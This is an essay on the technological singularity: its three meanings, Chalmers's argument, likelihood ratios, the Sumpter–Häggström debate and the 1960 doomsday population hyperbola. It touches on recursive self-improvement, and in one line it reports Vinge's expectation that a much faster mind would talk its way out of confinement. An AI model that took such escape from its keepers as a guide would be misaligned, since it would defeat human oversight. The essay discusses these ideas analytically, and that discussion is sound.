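# The Technological Singularity as a Question of Weak Evidence: Which Arguments Can Still Forecast It

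## What the singularity is and what makes evidence weak

The technological singularity is a proposed break in history after which machine intelligence, or technical progress more broadly, grows far faster than it did before. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote about a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, on progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, traces the present use of the term to a 1983 opinion article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in a 2005 book.

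No singularity has happened, so people who forecast one or dismiss the idea have to argue from indirect evidence: long-run growth curves, comparisons with earlier upheavals such as farming and industry, expert opinion, models of how AI research might feed on itself, and measurements of AI progress. Prominent researchers now treat the question as a practical one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), a group that included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued from "preliminary evidence" that years of AI advances could arrive within months or less. How much such evidence should change someone's mind depends on which event they mean by "singularity" and what they would expect to see if that event were not coming.

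### Three meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that they fell into three main groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the discussion in much the same way on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, into accelerating change, an "event horizon" for prediction, and the intelligence explosion.

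Kurzweil's version of the singularity is based on accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of such a curve. Growth rates there remain finite, and the change looks like a break only to people who can no longer keep up. An observer should be able to see this singularity coming decades ahead by plotting doubling times and finding that they keep shrinking.

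Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) instead placed the break at the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, the point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a mind smarter than any human would do. Because a limit to prediction is hard to look for in advance, Vinge offered symptoms. Automation would reach higher and higher-level jobs, radical ideas would become commonplace sooner, and science fiction writers would find that careful extrapolation ended in the unknowable. He thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin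 to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever "wake up".

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Chalmers starts from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good only implies that the better machine would go on to design a still better one. Later writers call this repeated process recursive self-improvement, whether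 an AI system edits its own files or builds a new system.

An intelligence explosion would involve a feedback loop, which is harder to observe than a rising trend. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors. This shows that AI participates in research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback loop also requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for making further improvements, and that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself demonstrate this. The loop may also run in several places. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI-driven gains in software, chip technology and chip production, and holds that software alone might suffice. An observer who tracked only chip production could therefore miss an explosion driven by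 software.

Chalmers adds a "speed explosion", which people often run together with Good's idea. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double processing speed, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

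2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, speed reaches infinity in year four. Physical limits would stop the process well before then, though Chalmers sees no reason to think that human processing is anywhere near those limits. The machines in this scenario become faster but no more intelligent. Either explosion could happen without the other, since Good's requires only that machines become more intelligent. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion.

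Evidence for one meaning of the singularity can fail to support the others. Human engineers, however good their tools, drove the doublings on Kurzweil's graph, so the graph has little bearing on whether AI systems could take over the engineering and speed it up. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams argued for a law of acceleration in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, an argument that did not depend on thinking machines. Conversely, an intelligence explosion might follow a long period of little hardware progress if a software discovery triggered it.

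Yudkowsky writes that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other, but the strong versions tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the world will stay predictable afterward, which contradicts the strong form of Vinge's idea. The forecaster also assumes that superhuman designers would not steepen the trend, which contradicts the strong form of Good's. A perfect fit to Kurzweil's curve late in this century would therefore be evidence against an intelligence explosion.

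### Whether, when and how fast

Even with one meaning fixed, "will there be a singularity?" contains three questions. Chalmers's version of the argument is useful here because he attaches separate qualifiers to each step. He writes AI for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

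1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Whether the singularity happens depends on the links in the chain and on the defeaters. Its timing depends mostly on "before long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries. Its speed depends on "soon after", which he takes to mean within decades, though he says "within years" would not be unreasonable.

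People can combine the answers in almost any way. In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Vinge was more definite about the date and would have been surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030. Sandberg notes that people also disagree about whether one machine or small group would pull ahead of everyone else or the whole economy would speed up together.

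The same distinction applies to the evidence. Better scores on AI tests may lead someone to forecast human-level AI sooner while giving them almost no evidence about whether the next step would take a week or thirty years. Chalmers discounted hardware trends even as evidence about the date, because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

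### Credences and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as Chalmers's "somewhere over one-half." How an observation should change a credence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This rule is easiest to use when the credence is expressed as odds.

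odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone with a credence of 10% in an intelligence explosion this century has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as probable if the explosion is coming as if it is not has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the odds to 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or 18%. A likelihood ratio of 100 would raise them to 100 to 9, or 92%. A ratio of 1 would leave the credence at 10%, and a ratio of one half would lower it to about 5%.

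Weak evidence is an observation whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should move a credence, but only a little. It is easy to mistake for strong evidence because an observation can fit a theory perfectly and still be weak. Vinge, for example, treats automation in higher-level jobs as a symptom of an approaching singularity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this automation is 90% probable if a singularity is coming and 60% probable if technology is merely advancing as usual. Observing it gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a credence of 10% to 14%.

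Giving the likelihood ratio as a number also exposes disagreements that the word "weak" hides. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, for example, one participant allowed that the sight of uneaten stars "weakly" suggests that aliens don't eat stars. Another asked for his likelihood ratio, and someone else suggested figures of about 0.99 and 0.01, given that aliens exist within radio range. Those figures give a ratio of 99, which would make the evidence close to decisive.

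### Where the weakness comes from

No singularity has happened yet, so nobody can look up how often rapid AI progress came before an intelligence explosion and how often it came before a plateau. Both halves of the ratio are therefore judgement calls. Forecasters also get little feedback. Chalmers's credence about 2100 can't be checked until 2100. Good's predicted date, the end of the twentieth century, has passed, but one miss teaches a forecaster much less than a weather forecaster learns in a month.

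The singularity has few independent historical precedents. The economist Robin Hanson counts perhaps four earlier jumps to a faster mode of growth, starting with animal brains. These amount to fewer than four independent cases, because farming could not have begun without humans, or industry without farming.

The event being forecast is also vaguely defined. One of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity" is the point when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Another is the rate of progress going to infinity. The same slowdown would confirm a forecast in the first sense and refute one in the second, so a forecaster who doesn't specify the meaning can claim success either way.

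Many of the people making the forecasts also have a stake in the answer. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki's co-authors on the September 2026 paper include a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. If somebody would issue the same warning whether or not it were true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. It isn't obvious that this applies here, since the co-authors are asking governments to oversee work that their own employers do. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would shield their companies from competitors, but Andreessen has money in AI himself. Fisher and Severini think the disagreement over whether AI will transform society has more to do with beliefs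 about history and technological change than with technical facts. If they are right, technical expertise makes an expert's opinion stronger evidence on some parts of the question than on others.

The last cause, and the hardest to detect from outside, is that people choose arguments after they have chosen the conclusion. Yudkowsky suspects this of many appeals to a reference class, which is a set of past cases taken to be similar enough to a new case to predict it. A sceptic can group the singularity with failed prophecies of a new world, while a believer can group it with the origin of life. Almost any conclusion has some precedent that suits it, so people are about as likely to find one if the conclusion is false as if it is true.

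### Inside view and outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on how a reference class turned out, without using the details of the new case, while an inside view is based on those details and the causes at work. Yudkowsky recounts the experiments on deadlines that gave the outside view much of its good reputation.

In one study, experimenters asked a group of people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before on average. Both groups finished three days before Christmas on average, so the extra detail had made the forecasts worse. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when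 they had completed similar tasks in the past, the students also said one day before the deadline, so they had known enough to forecast correctly but had not used that knowledge.

Yudkowsky accepts these results and asks why the method works so well there. A researcher could collect hundreds of cases of students facing deadlines, and the next essay would resemble those cases about as closely as they resemble one another. Much the same forces act in each. Predicting the next case is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. The record is therefore strong evidence, while a student's claim that "this time will be different" is weak evidence, because students who finish at the last minute say it too.

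People have no sample of self-improving AIs from which to forecast. Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued at length over which precedents come closest, and Hanson objected to the suggestion that he wanted to end the debate with a single projection. He describes outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use abstractions close to what can be observed directly, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He thinks what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are, and he would test "intelligence" and "self-improving" by asking how well forecasts built on them have done.

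That seems a fair demand, but the deadline experiments do not show who meets it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described the outside view as ordinary reasoning that leaves out some evidence to make up for flaws in the reasoner. This helps only when using the evidence would do more harm than good, as it did in the experiments on shopping and essays. Nobody has been able to run the same comparison for an event that has never happened.

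Yudkowsky prefers what he calls the weak inside view, causal reasoning that yields only rough, qualitative predictions. For example, he predicts that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively, and that this will happen locally rather than through the whole economy. Because this forecast gives no date, it avoids the students' mistake, but it is also very hard to prove wrong.

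## Whether claims about the singularity can be tested at all

A forecast that is very hard to prove wrong may contain no testable claim. Some critics conclude that there is no evidence about the singularity. Others accept that there is some but think it is too weak to justify a probability. Defenders of the subject disagree with both, holding that weak evidence exists and that people can't avoid relying on it. This disagreement matters in practice because someone who thinks there is no evidence has no reason to watch AI research for signs of a singularity.

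### The charge of nonsense

In October 2013 the mathematician Olle Häggström invited a sceptical colleague, Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to write on his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) found no logical errors in the texts that Häggström had shown him, but called the arguments "nonsense" because they had no connection to sense data.

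Sumpter asks the reader to imagine someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who has just seen a wheeled chariot for the first time. This person predicts chariots that need no horses, tracks that cover the planet, and flying machines with bombs that can wipe out a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and say to get on with the harvest. The visionary then wonders whether a chariot could carry crops, and builds a four-wheeled waggon. The wild predictions all came true, but Sumpter still sides with the neighbours because, given only the sight of one chariot, the waggon was vastly more probable than the bomber. Scientists build a model, test its predictions against data and revise it, and he thinks talk of an intelligence explosion never goes through this process.

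Sumpter's story compares the waggon with the bomber, but they are not rival predictions, because both came true. The rival of "people will one day build flying bombers" is "people never will", so a likelihood ratio has to compare how probable a chariot is in each of those two worlds. Wheeled vehicles are presumably a little more probable in a world that will later produce aircraft. If so, the chariot is evidence for the bomber, with a ratio barely above 1, and the story therefore supports a verdict of "very weak" rather than "none".

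Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, attacks the same comparison with an example from running. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts. He put his chance of finishing the next one at about 0.97 and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at about 0.995, although the whole race is 42 times as long. Success at a much harder task can therefore be almost as probable as success at an easy one. One of his readers thought the example favoured Häggström's side too much, since a race only repeats the same effort, and suggested rockets instead. The reader argued that nobody in 1919 could have known whether a moon flight was improbable, though someone could have pointed to Robert Goddard's trouble with flying a rocket straight for ten metres and called a moon flight extremely improbable.

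Sumpter answered that he had never called an intelligence explosion unlikely and that he doesn't know whether one will happen. He also gave a better argument than the chariot, which is that a forecaster needs a model of the underlying process that has already worked elsewhere to assign a probability to a hypothesis. Such a model exists for Häggström's race and has been tested on him and many other runners. For the intelligence explosion, Sumpter could start from bioengineering, hardware trends or the programs that play the quiz game Jeopardy, but every model would contain many parameters that he could not estimate. Some of these models would predict an explosion and others would not, and if they all fit the data equally well, the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

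The same worry applies to the numbers that believers attach to each step of their case. These estimates can be consistent and support one another without being based on anything observed. Splitting the argument into steps doesn't fix this by itself, because a forecaster who guesses ten likelihood ratios has replaced one guess with ten. It helps only where someone can identify data that bear on a particular step.

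### Data that inform and data that settle

Häggström thinks that people can test claims about the singularity against data, and he gives three examples of such data: the observed exponential growth of hardware performance (Moore's law), the fact that the laws of nature have produced intelligent life at least once, and the growing body of research on biases in human thinking. He says that none of these data imply an intelligence explosion, and he is agnostic about whether one is likely. The data are inputs to a theory that researchers can revise as the data change.

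Cheap computing, the existence of human intelligence and human biases all have likelihood ratios close to 1. Cheap computing may be necessary for an intelligence explosion, but computing would also have become cheaper if nobody ever found the right software. Another commenter on the blog noted that human life span and world population have also risen steeply, and that those curves can't be extrapolated at will. The existence of human intelligence shows that matter can produce minds. It is much weaker evidence about minds beyond the human level. It is also much weaker evidence about how easily minds arise, since anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where they did. Human biases suggest that there is room for better reasoners, but don't show how hard it would be to build one. Together these observations make an intelligence explosion look possible, but they leave open whether each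 improvement would make the next one easier.

That open question complicates Häggström's comparison with climate science. He points out that climate scientists make claims about the future that nobody can test today, deducing them from things they can observe, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the feedback from water vapour. As a more extreme case, he observes that nobody has ever tested whether a newborn would survive half an hour immersed in fuming nitric acid, yet chemistry and physiology leave no doubt that it would not. A claim can therefore be scientific without a direct test. But the deduction is only as good as the theory that connects its parts, and Häggström concedes that climate science has an incomparably firmer basis than arguments about the singularity. In his view, those arguments still lack, among other things, an account of the return on cognitive investment,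 meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has.

He recommends a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky as the best data-informed work he knows on this question. As an example of the paper's method, its announcement, *New report*, treats the growth of hominid brains over evolutionary time as evidence that extra brain size brought increasing returns in fitness, presumably because the wiring of brains was improving. This connects the fossil record to a claim about AI, but only indirectly. Sumpter thought the paper had far too much theory and historical name-dropping for the amount of data in it.

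He suggested that readers check how much of Darwin's *Origin of Species* is careful discussion of data and how much is theory, then do the same with an article on the intelligence explosion. He added that lack of data is no excuse, because there are vast quantities from neurobiology, genetics, brain scans and learning algorithms. This is a reasonable criticism of the literature in 2013. But it undermines the charge that the question is nonsense, because if neurobiology and learning algorithms could bear on it, there is evidence to consider.

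Häggström tried to settle the matter by asking whether Sumpter wanted data that inform a theory of the intelligence explosion or data that conclusively show that one is possible and likely. He agreed that nobody has the second kind. Sumpter wanted the first kind and thought the available data too poor to support any prediction. By the end they differed mainly over how much one can deduce from a given amount of data. Häggström was willing to deduce more because the stakes are so high, which is a reason to study the question but does not change any likelihood ratio.

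Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that the future of AI is very uncertain but argue that this doesn't excuse anyone from predicting it. People still have to decide whether to fund AI safety research, and either decision implies some forecast. Someone who declines to fund it apparently doesn't think that AI is near.

The argument works against people who claim to have no opinion. Sumpter himself wrote that where a claim falls between nonsense and solid science becomes clear once somebody must divide up a research budget. But a choice reveals less about what someone believes than Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest, because a funder might think that AI is close and still refuse to pay for research that looks useless. Forcing someone to guess also doesn't make the guess better informed. How to act on a small probability is a separate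 problem that depends on the stakes and the cost of acting.

### Whether the evidence supports a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object specifically to numerical estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster has three ways of persuading a sceptic of such an estimate, and that all of them fail.

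A forecaster can argue by induction, as a car insurer does from the accident records of similar drivers. The insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses, which is accurate enough for its business. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent, but forecasters could compare it with other withdrawals from international agreements. Extinction from AI has even less precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor say it differs from the other cases in "degree, not kind", but they think the proposed precedents, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence of whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

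The forecaster can also deduce the number from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust from its impact to ruin agriculture. For AI, people have assumed that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain and then estimated how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far more tenuous than the asteroid model, and they note that the assumptions don't address loss of control at all.

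That leaves subjective judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%, after months in which the participants tried to persuade each other. One might trust whoever has the better record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record can hide a large error about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. Call this floor ε. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor matters for only a fraction ε of events, and the gap in average score is tiny: on the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Random variation in the scores swamps so small a gap until the number of forecasts N reaches roughly

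N ≈ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) or N ≈ 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

With ε = 0.01, identifying the better forecaster takes about a hundred million forecasts under one rule and about a trillion under the other.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning. This criticism is misplaced, because Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. A reader's comment under the essay makes the stronger point that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If the evidence can't support a number, it is hard to see how it supports that forecast.

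Their argument applies only partly to the singularity. They call two uncertainties central, developing superintelligence and losing control of it, but a singularity involves only the first. Their objection to induction is strong for an intelligence explosion, which has no close precedent, but weaker for a singularity defined as a jump in economic growth, because the industrial revolution was such a jump, though there have been very few. Their objection to brain-based estimates of computing needs applies in full, since forecasters use the same estimates to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

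The scoring problem is much less severe for a singularity because it concerns tiny probabilities, and many credences in a singularity are not tiny (Chalmers's was above one half). By the same formula, a forecaster with a floor of 10% would stand out after about ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, a large but no longer absurd number. If people survived a singularity, they could also check the forecasts. Skill at predicting elections still may not transfer to predicting machine intelligence.

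Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because success with earlier milestones is evidence of skill with later ones, but they warn about how the milestones are defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Forecasters therefore have a respectable way to test the first step of Chalmers's argument, the arrival of human-level AI, if they can agree on what would count as human-level. The later steps, from human-level AI to something far beyond it, don't yet have a record of similar milestones.

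Another commenter argued that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, which forecasts rarely specify. A forecast of an asteroid impact can assume that people do nothing, but an AI forecast cannot, because people have to build the AI. Chalmers had in effect already dealt with part of this problem with the phrase "barring defeaters", which makes his forecast conditional on nobody stopping the process. A ban on AI research would therefore leave his claim untested rather than refute it.

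Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from a standard for governments, which should be able to justify a restriction to the people it burdens. Someone who is only deciding what to believe can meet a lower standard. A rough range with reasons can be enough for that, even though it shouldn't be the basis for a law.

### What an observer could see beforehand

A prediction of a unique event can be tested before the event happens if the event is more likely to follow some observations than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a credence of 10% in an intelligence explosion within twenty years. They look for AI systems that speed up AI research and lead to new systems that speed it up by even more. They think they have an 80% chance of seeing this within ten years if the explosion is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. Seeing it would raise their credence to 31% (a likelihood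 ratio of 4), and not seeing it in that time would lower their credence to about 3% (a ratio of one quarter).

The amount of observable evidence depends on the version of the singularity claim. Kurzweil's accelerating change, which predicts shrinking doubling times, is the easiest to test. A gradual intelligence explosion requires AI to take over research in stages, with measurable gains at each stage, and researchers are now trying to measure those gains.

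A sudden explosion would give little evidence in advance. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge describes researchers whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He supports the possibility by citing how fast malicious software can spread and the rise of humans among the animals. In his 1993 essay, the surprised researchers protest that all their earlier models were "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. The years before such an explosion would look much like years that led to no explosion, so almost every observation would have a likelihood ratio near 1. Neither AI progress nor its absence would then be much evidence about whether a sudden explosion is coming.

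El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tries to use the absence of early signs as evidence. He finds no case of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. He writes that experiments aimed at it produced small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers devised every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

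This argument has a sound form, and it contradicts the charge that the singularity claim is nonsense, because a claim without observable consequences could not lose support when nothing is observed. But sixty years without an explosion is weak evidence. For most of that period no machine could do AI research, so Good's process could not have started, and the absence of an explosion was nearly certain whether or not one was coming. If that absence was 95% probable with an explosion coming and 99% probable without one, it lowers a 10% credence in a coming explosion to 9.6%. The last few years of the record matter much more, but any account of them also goes out of date fastest. Less than a year after El Louadi wrote, Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors reported that AI systems were writing most of the code in the companies that build them.

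El Louadi's graph of smooth progress has a more basic flaw. He presents its straight line of "observed" improvement as proof that no self-acceleration has occurred, but he calculated the line by converting growth in training compute into performance with a fixed formula. The line would look the same even if AI systems had begun to invent better methods, so its likelihood ratio is 1. He also reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top whatever happens to the underlying ability.

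One of Vinge's symptoms, the faster spread of radical ideas, shows that an early sign can be real and still be hard to interpret. When he began writing, such ideas seemed to take decades to enter the culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Either explanation would account for his impression, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

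A date makes a claim easier to test. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) kept to his window of 2005 to 2030 and called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. A nuclear war would therefore not count against his claim, but reaching 2031 with neither a catastrophe nor a singularity would.

### What Vinge's limit to prediction rules out

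Vinge's dates are consistent with his claim that human models fail at the singularity, because the claim concerns what happens once minds greater than ours are driving progress. Until then, the people and institutions doing the work are no smarter than the people forecasting it. A forecast of when they will build a mind greater than ours may be bad, but Vinge's argument gives no special reason to expect that.

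Vinge's limit on prediction affects forecasts of speed. Chalmers's step from AI+ to the far more intelligent AI++ depends on the work of AI+, so it comes after this limit. Someone can therefore consistently give a date for the first superhuman machine and decline to forecast the speed of the next stage. The limit may not be sharp. If AI systems do a growing share of the research leading to that machine, predicting the last few years before it arrives means predicting what those systems will discover.

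Even past the singularity, some things are easier to forecast than others. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge makes similar predictions. He expects that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement within a few years of its own time. He also expects that some machines of roughly human ability would still do routine work in a post-human world. But he warns that most such speculation imagines minds that are only faster than ours. He doubts that it tells us much about qualitatively different minds, since a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight.

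The strong form of Vinge's claim, that nobody can predict anything about the aftermath of the singularity, is the version that observers can test least beforehand. It could still be shown to be false afterward, if superhuman machines arrived and human forecasters went on predicting the economy about as well as before.

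## Extrapolating long-run growth curves

Forecasters who name a year for the singularity have often done so by fitting a curve to past population, output or computing power and extending it into the future. Henry Adams found his law of acceleration in coal output and later applied it to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later forecasters had better data and statistics, but whether they get a date at all still depends on the kind of curve they choose.

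### How a curve yields a date

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a million or a billion. The population will eventually pass any number, but it never becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case, the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population N, so doubling the population quadruples the yearly increase and doubles the percentage growth rate:

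dN/dt = N²/C

Here C is a constant. The solution is

N = C/(t* − t)

where t* is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, explain the square by counting pairs. A population of N has about N²/2 possible pairs, so a population whose growth depends on interactions between two members will follow this equation.

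If C is 200 billion and the population is 2 billion, 100 years remain until t*. The population reaches 4 billion after 50 years, 8 billion after another 25, and 16 billion after another 12½. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

A forecaster can find t* by taking the reciprocal of the formula. Since 1/N = (t* − t)/C, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. But any falling straight line eventually reaches zero, so a forecaster who fits this formula to a growing population will always get a date, and the data determine which year it is.

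Other formulas describe growth that is faster than exponential but give no date for a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity N that grows at a rate proportional to N log N. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but N remains finite at every date. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not enough to show that it will become infinite in finite time.

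### The doomsday forecast of 1960

The best-known date obtained by extrapolating a hyperbola is Friday, 13 November 2026. It comes from *Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They disagreed with the usual model of population growth, in which crowding slows growth until the population levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. They argued that humans are different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster, and they set out to estimate how much faster.

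They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The estimates differed from it by about 7% (root mean square), which is surprisingly little for two thousand years that included several technological revolutions.

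The decimal .87 in the fitted year corresponds to 13 November. The margin of error was ±5.5 years, so naming Friday the 13th was obviously a joke, as was the remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The paper's serious purpose was to argue for limiting family size. Science News nevertheless ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

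To show that their 2026 doomsday date was reliable, von Foerster and his colleagues asked what earlier rulers could have calculated from the evidence available to them. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of that date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers expected their own estimate to be within about ten years. However, this check only compares earlier fits with a later one, since there was no doomsday to compare them with.

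The improvement is also smaller when each error is measured against the time remaining until 2026. The 300-year error is about a quarter of the time remaining after Charlemagne, and the 110-year error is about a quarter of the time remaining after Elizabeth I. For Napoleon and for the 1960 paper, the fraction is about a seventh. The error in years shrinks mainly because fewer years are left. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model of self-accelerating growth in which improvements arrive at random. They prove that uncertainty about the remaining time, as a fraction of that time, does not shrink as the explosion approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter.

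### When and why the fit broke

The fitted formula gives a population for any year before 2026, which can be compared with the United Nations' estimates of what happened.

| Year | 1960 formula | UN estimate (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

In 1975 the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the doomsday it predicted. Anyone who compared only the population totals would have thought the forecast had been working for 34 years.

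The growth rates show that the formula had already failed. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, which gives only 1.7% for 1968 but 3.7% for 2000 and 14% for 2020. Growth stopped accelerating eight years after the paper appeared, but population was already above the curve, so the curve took another quarter of a century to overtake it. In October 2026, a month before the predicted doomsday, Li and colleagues reported that world population was still finite.

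The curve stopped fitting the data because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Roodman explains that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep fed more people but hardly raised living standards. Over the last century or so, most of the gains have gone into living standards instead. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) explains that if technological progress depends on the number of people who can have ideas, slower population growth cancels its acceleration.

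No one could have predicted this from the 24 estimates, because growing wealth had increased the world's population for almost the entire period. Von Foerster and his colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology, having kept pace with population for over 100 generations, would do so for at least three more. They were wrong to assume that population growth would also keep accelerating.

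### From population to economic output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola. More people produce more ideas, and an idea that one person uses remains available to everyone else. These ideas improve technology, which feeds more people, who produce more ideas. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer found that the growth rate of population over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, and that equations linking population to technology produce hyperbolic growth in both.

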